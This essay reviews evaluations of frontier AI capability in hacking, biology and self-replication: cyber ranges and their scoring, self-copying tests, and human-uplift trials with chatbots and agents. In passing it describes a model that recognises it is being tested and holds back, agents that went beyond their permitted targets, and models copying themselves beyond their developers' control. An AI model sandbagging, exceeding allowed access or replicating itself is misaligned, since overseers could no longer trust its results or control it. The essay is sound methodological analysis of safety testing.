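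Results can also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of CyScenarioBench's ten scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%. OpenAI uses the more generous measure for its own internal ranges, counting a range as passed if the model succeeds in any of 16 attempts. Under this rule, a model with only a 5% chance per attempt would pass 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56), assuming the attempts are independent. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, it would almost certainly have passed. The rule suits a cautious developer that wants to know whether a model can ever succeed, but it is much less useful for predicting whether an attacker with one chance at a particular target would.

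### How SOLVE+ scores a whole operation

A success rate means little unless we know how hard the operation was. Irregular's earlier scoring system, SOLVE, rated the difficulty of finding and exploiting software flaws. A full operation needs other skills too, so *Introducing SOLVE+* adds four: gathering information, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning the whole operation. SOLVE+ rates how hard the test would be for a human, before any model attempts it.

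The people who design a scenario divide it into steps and score the skills that each step needs, usually from 0 to 10. They then combine the scores for a step. If the five skills other than planning have scores c₁ to c₅, then

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4)

The formula treats each extra point as a large increase in difficulty, so the hardest skill has the most effect on the overall score. Subtracting 4 ensures that skills that score zero add nothing. For example, a step that scores 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for staying hidden gets 3.2 overall. If both skills score 3.0, the step gets 3.7.

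The same kind of formula combines the n steps into a score for the whole operation, and planning then adds up to two points:

total score = planning ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Suppose an operation has ten steps that each score 3.0, which Irregular considers within reach of a newcomer. The steps together score about 5.3, and adding the maximum of two points for planning would bring the total to 7.3, enough to count as hard. A long operation can be hard even if no single step is. But how hard depends on the two-point maximum, which Irregular describes as its current best estimate.

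SOLVE+ is useful mainly because it keeps the separate scores. Irregular tried it on a published ten-step imitation of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The whole operation scored 5.4, or medium difficulty, though the hardest step scored only 3.4. The need to stay hidden added almost nothing to the difficulty of the two hardest steps but accounted for most of the difficulty of an easier one. A tester could use these scores to see whether a model failed at a technical step or at avoiding detection.

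Irregular proposes reading the score as uplift, reasoning that a model that completes an expert-level step gives its user expert-level ability. This goes too far because the test doesn't include a user. Someone still has to choose a target, direct the model and recognise when it has gone wrong, and novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology study often did worse with models than the models did alone. Irregular's proposal is a merged claim because it presents a full-chain result as uplift.

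### Reasons a simulation can understate ability

The gaps in a range usually make attacks look easier than they are, but other features of testing make them look harder. The most important is the limit on how much text a model can process. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined results from up to 12 models on seven tests, including The Last Ones and a set of hacking puzzles. Raising the limit substantially improved scores in several fields, including hacking. Newer models generally did better at the highest limits, so a low limit can hide progress between generations.

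When AISI tracks progress over time on its puzzles, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per puzzle, one-fortieth of the limit on The Last Ones. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest puzzles on every attempt. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit, so its earlier failures on that puzzle came from the limit rather than a lack of skill.

AISI has a good reason to keep the limit, because without it the newest models succeed so often that the puzzles no longer measure how difficult a task those models can handle. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. Removing the limit would make each model's estimate more realistic, but the estimates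 could no longer be compared over time.

AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could pay for many runs or much longer ones. But a cheap run has little value if the model never gets far, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest of the three, did worse on the range than a model released seven months earlier.

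How an attacker divides the budget also matters. In the non-hacking tests, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting it among separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model gradually changes a system as it works. Hacking a network is such a task. Each new attempt loses the access that the last one gained, so one long attempt may achieve what many short ones can't.

Models are also held back by weak tools, since AISI connects them to the range with fairly simple software that a determined attacker could improve on. A person could also steer the model when it gets stuck. Zorz reports AISI's view that either change, or a bigger budget, could improve the Zero Energy results. GPT-5.6 Sol could then succeed where it failed, while the two models that already succeeded every time could only improve in speed, cost or performance on harder networks.

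Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test and hold back. Ranges contain many clues, such as invented company names and networks where nobody does any work. A failure therefore may not show that the model lacks the ability, but holding back can't account for a success. Recognising a test could also make a model more willing to attack, because it may conclude that nobody would be harmed. The range would then measure its ability correctly but overstate its willingness to attack a real target.

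### Tests of self-copying

Researchers also simulate an AI making a working copy of itself. The fear is that a model that could do this without help might spread beyond its developers' control. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models could already copy themselves without help. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90%.

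The researchers had supplied most of what a model would need to spread in the real world. Both models were open, so anyone could download their files, and the researchers had put those files on a machine the model could control. They also provided computing power for a second copy, the software that let the model act, and the instruction to replicate. The model had to find the files, start the copy and deal with errors. It did not have to steal its own files from a secure company, pay for a computer or keep the copy running after someone noticed it.

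News coverage often left out these conditions. Live Science, for example, reported in January 2025 that AI could now replicate itself and that experts were terrified. The experiment did show that fairly ordinary models could complete a technical task with several steps and recover from some of their own mistakes. But the "red line" referred to uncontrolled spread, and the experiment tested only one part of that.

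AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's files out of its developer's systems, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running for a long time. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of success within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy files out of weakly protected systems, but struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably.

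Readers can easily overestimate the models from these numbers, because a model with only about a 7% chance of success per attempt has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. RepliBench also tested the parts separately, so a model that passed most of the tasks could still fail to connect them. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

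Later tests showed more success but did not close this gap. In 2025 the Fudan researchers repeated their experiment with 32 AI systems and reported that 11 could copy themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. This suggests that the technical step is becoming less of an obstacle, but the researchers still supplied the machine and the files. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but it still considered models unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. All of these results predate the models that solved Zero Energy, so they are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

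## Trials that give people AI help with biology

Only trials with human users can measure uplift. In biology, researchers have run these trials both on paper and in a wet lab (a physical laboratory), and the gains have been much larger on paper.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the largest published wet-lab trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked independently for eight weeks, with up to 156 hours of laboratory time each.

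Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that models the work of making a virus from its genetic code: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. For safety, Active Site chose a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The other two tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring genetic material.

Participants got a goal for each task but had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

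Active Site blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines. In an exit survey, four of the group's 76 participants admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. The models ran with their safety classifiers off, so the classifiers cannot explain the result.

According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

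| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was large enough to be statistically significant, so by the usual standard they could be due to chance. The difference in keeping cells alive came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap at this task was wider, 80% against 63%, and statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which check only whether AI helped and therefore reach significance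 more easily than the usual two-sided tests.

People with AI succeeded with the cells about six days sooner, and they generally got further through the other tasks. The researchers split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed each step except the last one in DNA assembly. These 21 results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Under a statistical model that counts only how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

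The trial was easier than real life in some ways. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so nobody had to set up a laboratory or carry one product through from beginning to end. It was also harder in some ways, because participants could not ask anyone for advice, study at home or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined person could do.

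### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, which, taken alone, would suggest that AI made people about a fifth less likely to succeed. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, made no difference, or more than doubled it.

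The trial was too small because fewer people in the internet group finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a gap that wide if it was real (the study's statistical power). Only 6.6% of the internet group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success (successes divided by failures), raising the success rate to about 12%, the trial would probably have reported no significant difference, because its power to detect that effect was only about 36%. Its power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 17%, was 73%.

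A much larger trial could settle the matter. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, and about 1,500 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 1.4 times that rate.

The trial is evidence against a large difference in success rates, but it does not rule out a large ratio. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The ratio of those rates, 2.25, lies inside the trial's confidence interval. The difference between them, 15 percentage points, does not fit the data, which are compatible with anything from about ten points worse with AI to about seven points better. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable large numbers of novices to do this work in eight weeks, but very weak evidence against AI having doubled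 the small number who could.

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model, in which the results for each task inform the estimates for the others. The model estimates that AI help increased success on a "typical" task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helped at all. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task is, by coincidence, the same as the upper limit for the whole sequence in the simple comparison. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it is reliable only to the extent that the tasks resemble each other. Its best estimate is that AI helped modestly, with a fair chance that it didn't help.

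Active Site attributes the low completion rate to the chances of success at each task multiplying, but this only partly explains it. Nobody could attempt to produce a virus without first succeeding with the cells, so anyone who produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed the sequence. If success at those two tasks were independent, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual figures were 5% and 7%, so the same few people tended to succeed at everything. They may also have been the people who needed AI least, in which case completion of the whole sequence is a poor measure of uplift.

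### The Los Alamos pilot

Participants with AI also tended to do better in an earlier, much smaller wet-lab study. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

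On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein in three samples from the AI group and two from the other group. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in favour of the AI group would appear about a quarter of the time. Staff helped people who got stuck, so the figures do not show what anyone could do without staff help.

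The pilot is more useful for its lessons about design. The researchers recommend a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, because otherwise there is little room for AI to help. The Active Site trial shows that if almost nobody finishes with AI either, there are too few completions to compare. The pilot's researchers also recommend splitting the procedure into segments and letting everyone try each one, which avoids this problem.

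They also argue that such studies should aim for detailed description rather than statistical significance. Detailed description is useful for finding out where AI help fails. In early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. But such observations cannot measure how much AI raises the chance of success, which is what governments and companies usually want to know.

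### Why novices gained more at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology tasks that needed only a computer. The AI models were from the same period as the Active Site trial. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The 4.16 figure they report for this improvement is an odds ratio. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. With AI they beat the expert average of about 22%, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time.

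The small number of participants makes these results less reliable than they look. Ten people without a science background answered the multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The virology answers therefore came from at most ten people, however many questions there were. The other 47 participants had science backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one of the longer design or coding tasks.

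AI did not help on a long virology design task, where people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the part of the task where AI helps most, finding the right information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, which makes the comparison less reliable.

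Part of the contrast with the wet lab comes from different baselines. A group that scores 5% without AI can improve up to twentyfold. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the internet group kept their cells alive, so even a perfect assistant could have raised that rate by at most 1.8 times. The two studies also define success differently. Answering one question correctly is a much smaller achievement than completing three laboratory tasks that each take days. The fairest comparison is with single laboratory tasks, where AI seems to have helped a little.

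The most obvious explanation for the rest is hands-on skill. A novice can submit the model's answer unchanged in a test at a computer, but has to carry it out in a laboratory. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show techniques that are hard to put into words.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier because the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The results of the cell task give this argument some support. Active Site's researchers had expected the task to be hard, because people usually learn such work from a mentor, yet most novices in the internet group managed it. But more than four in five participants failed to assemble DNA, and about as many failed to produce a virus.

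The other likely explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. For DNA assembly, they often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner than the internet group but were about as likely to order the right materials. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

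An expert might have caught these errors, but a novice has little to check them against. Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than on a written test, where a wrong answer loses only one question. Wrong materials can waste days before anything visibly fails. Participants with AI seem to have noticed these problems, since they thought it less helpful in the last week than in the second. Over the same period, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

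Some participants may not have been good at using the AI. Two in five people in the AI group never gave a model a picture, although a photograph of the cells or equipment would have been an easy way to ask for help. Unskilled use would also help explain why the models in Zhang and colleagues' study often did better alone. But people in the Active Site trial who used the models more did not do better with the cells, so encouraging them to ask more questions might not have helped much.

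It matters which explanation is right, because better models would fix wrong advice without any change in the user but would do less about a user's poor manual skill in the lab.

### Experts planning on paper

The first well-known trials involved no laboratory work. In 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to answer questions about how someone might create a biological threat, with half of each group using GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In the same year, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND asked small teams to plan a hypothetical attack, and expert graders found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. The models RAND's teams used often refused to help, so the results may understate what those models could do. Both studies are now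 mainly of historical interest, since the models they tested are far behind today's.

More recent trials have found clearer gains. Anthropic describes one in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report it published with the model in April 2026. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

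The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet wrote significantly worse plans than the Mythos Preview group. Nobody wrote a complete plan. An earlier group using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, but the groups are too small for fine comparisons.

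The system card shows the graders' overall scores for the trial only in a chart, which people have read differently. One literature review gives 0.64 for the Mythos Preview group and 0.37 for the internet group, while another summary gives 0.27 for the internet group. The counts of critical failures are safer to cite.

A plan with four critical failures still does not work, although someone who tested it in a laboratory would have fewer mistakes to find and correct than with a plan that had seven. The trial ended with the written plan, and Anthropic warns that even a perfect plan would be hard to carry out. The company also had Mythos Preview write five plans without a human, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures. The biologists apparently added little to what the model could do alone, so the trial may be better evidence of the model's ability than of its effect on experts.

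In a separate exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to try to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Novices had the same problem with wrong advice, except that here the error began with the user.

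Anthropic ran further trials for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In one, six biologists with PhDs each paired up with an expert in using AI, and each pair designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one, and Anthropic suggests that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

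Six pairs are too few to show whether specialist knowledge made a difference. If it made none, the non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five, and they could still do so occasionally if it gave a moderate advantage. The trial also had no comparison group working without AI. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without it, compared with the 16 hours that the pairs had, but this estimate is much weaker evidence than a comparison group would have provided.

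Five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic attack, and all of their plans had critical gaps. That is reassuring, but outsiders can do little to check it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's chemical and biological tests of a later model. It agrees with the company's overall conclusion but objects that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, that the grading was subjective, and that Anthropic has disclosed no outside assessment of these risks.

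### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics of the Active Site trial think it tested the wrong people. A trained biologist knows what to ask, can spot a bad answer and already has laboratory skills, so AI may need to fill only a particular gap. The history of biological attacks also points towards trained people. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had graduate degrees, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

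The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass-casualty attack if they could. A country with 300 million people, 200,000 of them with biology PhDs, would then have about 300 such novices and an expected 0.2 such experts. If AI raised each of these novices' chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add 0.3 expected attacks. That is more than the 0.2 it would add by taking every expert from no chance of success to certain success.

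This calculation is less decisive than it looks. It assumes that the wish to attack is equally common in both groups, though nobody knows whether that is true, and it ignores the many people with some training but no PhD. It also depends on a change in novices' success that is too small for any trial to detect. The Active Site trial could not have detected an increase of a tenth of a percentage point, and neither could a trial a hundred times larger.

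The critics' better argument is that trained people can probably use a model's help before novices can, so a government that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will get its warning late. This holds regardless of how many potential attackers there are.

The evidence on who gains most is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students. The experts who examined Mythos Preview for Anthropic tended to find it most helpful in areas they knew least about, though one of them pointed out that people are worst at noticing errors in those areas.

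Wet-lab trials of trained biologists would help, but none appears to have been published. Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, explains some of the reasons in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research that could be misused needs more oversight. Experts also differ greatly, so two small groups may be unequal from the start. A researcher could reduce that problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, half of them starting with AI. The two tasks would have to be equally difficult, and those who started with AI would have to forget what they had learned from it before doing the second.

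### How quickly trials go out of date

Four leading models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models most participants had relied on were at least six months old.

METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests to judge the models released in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but Righetti thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. The proposal works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after the trial, which it can't do once it has published the model for anyone to download.

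No wet-lab trial of 2026 models seems to have been published yet. The closest evidence is the analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, who also looked at how newer models handle the problems that participants had faced. They found that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model gets both right. If wrong advice was holding novices back in 2025, a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift. Correct advice is still a single-task result, though, and novices would have to follow it in a laboratory to show whether uplift had increased, and by how much.

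## Trials that give people AI help with hacking

Hackers do nearly everything through a computer, where an AI agent can also work, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to carry out a model's advice by hand. The results of a hacking trial therefore depend heavily on whether participants ask a chatbot for advice or hand the whole job to an agent. RAND tested both approaches on the same challenges and got very different results.

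### RAND's trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people attempted exercises in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds, in some cases including cybersecurity. Half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

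The exercises formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish. AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain, and almost nobody completed the harder ones with or without it. As in the Active Site trial, so few completions provide little evidence of how much AI multiplied anyone's chances, but they do show that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable most people to carry out these attacks.

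On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. AI may help the least skilled people most, but the groups are too small to be sure. If the trial had equal numbers of novices and technical participants, each gain is the difference between two groups of about 39 people, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way.

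Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both, rather than making them better at every step. This kind of help does little to help people finish if the bottleneck comes later. It could still lead more people to keep trying, and Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

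Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. If AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed, their times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

The models also refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial with the safety classifiers off, so RAND's trial better reflects what an ordinary user would have experienced but shows less of what the models could do.

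### The re-test with agents

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a second study that changed how to interpret the first one's results. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. They used publicly available versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6.

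The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had eight hours. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and intervened only to get around frozen processes.

The trial used 2025 models as chatbots and the re-test used 2026 models as agents, so the results don't show whether the improvement came from better models or from letting them act. RAND could separate the two by running the older models in Claude Code and giving people the newer ones as chatbots. The answer matters little for judging what a novice can do today, though, because a novice can already use the newer models as agents.

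### Helping a person and replacing the person's skill

A trial with chatbots measures one route to harm, in which a person asks questions, understands the answers and carries out the attack. The person's own ability therefore limits what the help can achieve. When an agent carries out the attack, the person only needs to start the agent.

Suppose 2% of novices can complete an attack with a chatbot's help, while an agent completes it in 90% of attempts. Even if only a third of novices managed to install the agent and let it work without interfering, about 30% of all novices would succeed. The 2% would still be correct for chatbots, but it would not be the most that novices could achieve with AI. For the same reason, the lack of significant uplift in RAND's trial does not set an upper limit on the risk from agents.

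A trial could detect this change directly. If AI only helps, skilled people should still do better with it than novices do. If it replaces skill, novices and experts should both do about as well as the agent alone. Novices gained more than experts on RAND's easiest chain, but this is at most weak evidence that AI is replacing skill, because the trial tested chatbots rather than agents and the difference could be due to chance.

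Data from a hacking competition suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams with agents gained a lot, but less-skilled teams did worse with them. Teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Hack The Box, which published the analysis, also ran the contest. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every beginner with an agent will perform as well as the agent can.

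RAND's title says "within reach of novices", but no novices took part in its re-test. The title is therefore a merged claim, presenting what agents did in prepared challenges as uplift. It is more plausible than most such claims because the researchers deliberately left hacking knowledge out of their prompts. But they knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise a frozen process. A novice might give up, or interfere with an agent that was doing well.

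Anthropic studied real cases of people using AI for hacking, and rated 33% of these people as medium or high risk in the first half of the study period and 56% in the second. It also found that working across all the stages of an attack was no longer limited to the most technically sophisticated people. This fits the idea that agents are replacing skill, but the study covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed, and a change in what it notices could also change the percentages.

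Under one part of OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems "without human intervention". A trial that only measures how much a chatbot helps people cannot show whether a model has reached that threshold.

### How far the re-test carries over to real attacks

The re-test had no control group, but this matters less because people in the earlier trial had attempted the same challenges, and almost none of them had completed the harder chains in eight hours. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The more serious gap is that nobody measured how well novices do with the agent.

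The time and cost figures are also less certain because, in at least one case, an agent saved time and money by finding and using progress that a different model had already made on the target. Not every agent, then, started from the same point as the people in the trial. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack.

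The targets were passive and prepared, like those in the easier cyber ranges. The re-test also did not cover choosing a target or using access to make money or cause damage, though an agent might help with both.

The re-test also does not show how much agents add to what novices could already do. RAND argues that unskilled attackers used to depend on malicious code written by others, whereas Claude Code can now write it on demand. But working code for a well-known flaw may already be public, in which case the agent saves a novice effort without making a new attack possible. Agents should make more difference where no ready-made code exists or where an attack requires several steps.

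Active defenders can make a large difference, at least when both sides are AI. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 2026) ran an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. On a military-grade network, the defender reduced the number of machines the attacker took over from all 16 to zero. On a company network, it reduced the number by 45% and slowed the attacker to about a third of its former speed.

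The outcome also depended on which model defended the company network. A smaller model noticed the attacker ten times sooner than the larger model had, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security AI or simulated networks. No people took part, so the study cannot show how a novice with an agent would fare against a human security team.

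### A trial of people working with an agent

The closest published study to the trial that RAND's re-test calls for is *Beyond Automation*, from November 2026. Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired participants mainly by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. The other had no AI.

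Each participant had eight hours to attack a separate copy of the same simulated network. Participants could reach only the outer part of the network at the start and had to break through it to reach the internal part. Experts checked the weaknesses that participants reported and scored each one from 1 to 8 for severity. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
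|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Average number of confirmed weaknesses | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Attempts that went outside the permitted targets | 2 | 15 | 1 |

With the agent, 65% of people reached the internal network, compared with 15% without it. If AI made no difference, a gap this wide would appear only about three times in a thousand. Everyone in both groups had broken into the outer part, so the agent helped at the step where most people without it got stuck. The best individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI, though.

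Whether the agent helped people or replaced them depends on the measure. The agent alone scored higher than the typical person using it, so by score people added nothing on average. But most people using the agent reached the internal network, and the agent alone did not. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together can make progress that neither easily makes alone. A single run of the agent alone is weak evidence for this, because an agent with the same 65% chance of reaching the network as the people using it would fail about one time in three.

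The records of what participants did are better evidence. Without a human, the agent kept working on one web application and never got further. One participant, whose agent had stalled on the same application, directed it to a different one and got through. A second participant kept going after the agent reported that it had run out of options, and later reached the internal network. A third accepted a similar report and gave up.

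Participants intervened 1,131 times in total, with each person stepping in about once every eight or nine minutes. Nearly half of the interventions told the agent what to do next. Participants contributed judgement about where to look and when to persist, while the agent did most of the technical work. Everyone in the study had experience, so the results cannot show whether a novice would have made the same decisions.

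Checking the agent's work also took skill. Experts rejected about a quarter of the weaknesses that people with AI reported, and in one case the agent had described an account takeover that it never demonstrated. People with AI made 505 attempts on targets they weren't permitted to attack, compared with 8 by people without it, though four participants made most of these. Such stray activity could matter even to a criminal who didn't care about permission, because it could reveal the attack on a monitored network.

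### What a better trial would need

No published trial appears to combine current agents, defended targets and a realistic comparison group. Yu and colleagues used an agent, but they chose its model partly because it seldom refused hacking requests, and the network apparently had no live defenders. AISI's Zero Energy result suggests that stronger agents might need much less direction.

Adding defenders to a trial would make it more realistic but harder to interpret. Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests cost much more and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. A trial with only one security team would measure that team as much as the attackers. Researchers could use several teams and include some attempts with no defenders, to show how much the defence changed the result. The defenders should also have AI, because real defenders increasingly do, and a test that gives it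 only to the attackers ignores how it helps defenders.

A comparison group without any AI is becoming unrealistic. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, nearly all apparently in mainland China, and 95% had used AI tools for this work in the previous year. A trial could therefore use two comparison groups. A group with no AI would show how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do, and a group with the best agent that anyone can already download would show what releasing a new model would add. A company deciding whether to release a model mainly needs the second comparison.

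Researchers should run the agent alone about as many times as people attempt the task. They also need to include both novices and experienced hackers to tell whether skill still matters.

New agents could make such a trial outdated before it is published, as happened to RAND's. Researchers can check for this within days, without recruiting anyone, by running an agent on the same network again. If an agent now succeeds alone where agents used to fail, the trial's results for people are probably out of date.

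## Whether AI that finishes tasks speeds up software and AI research

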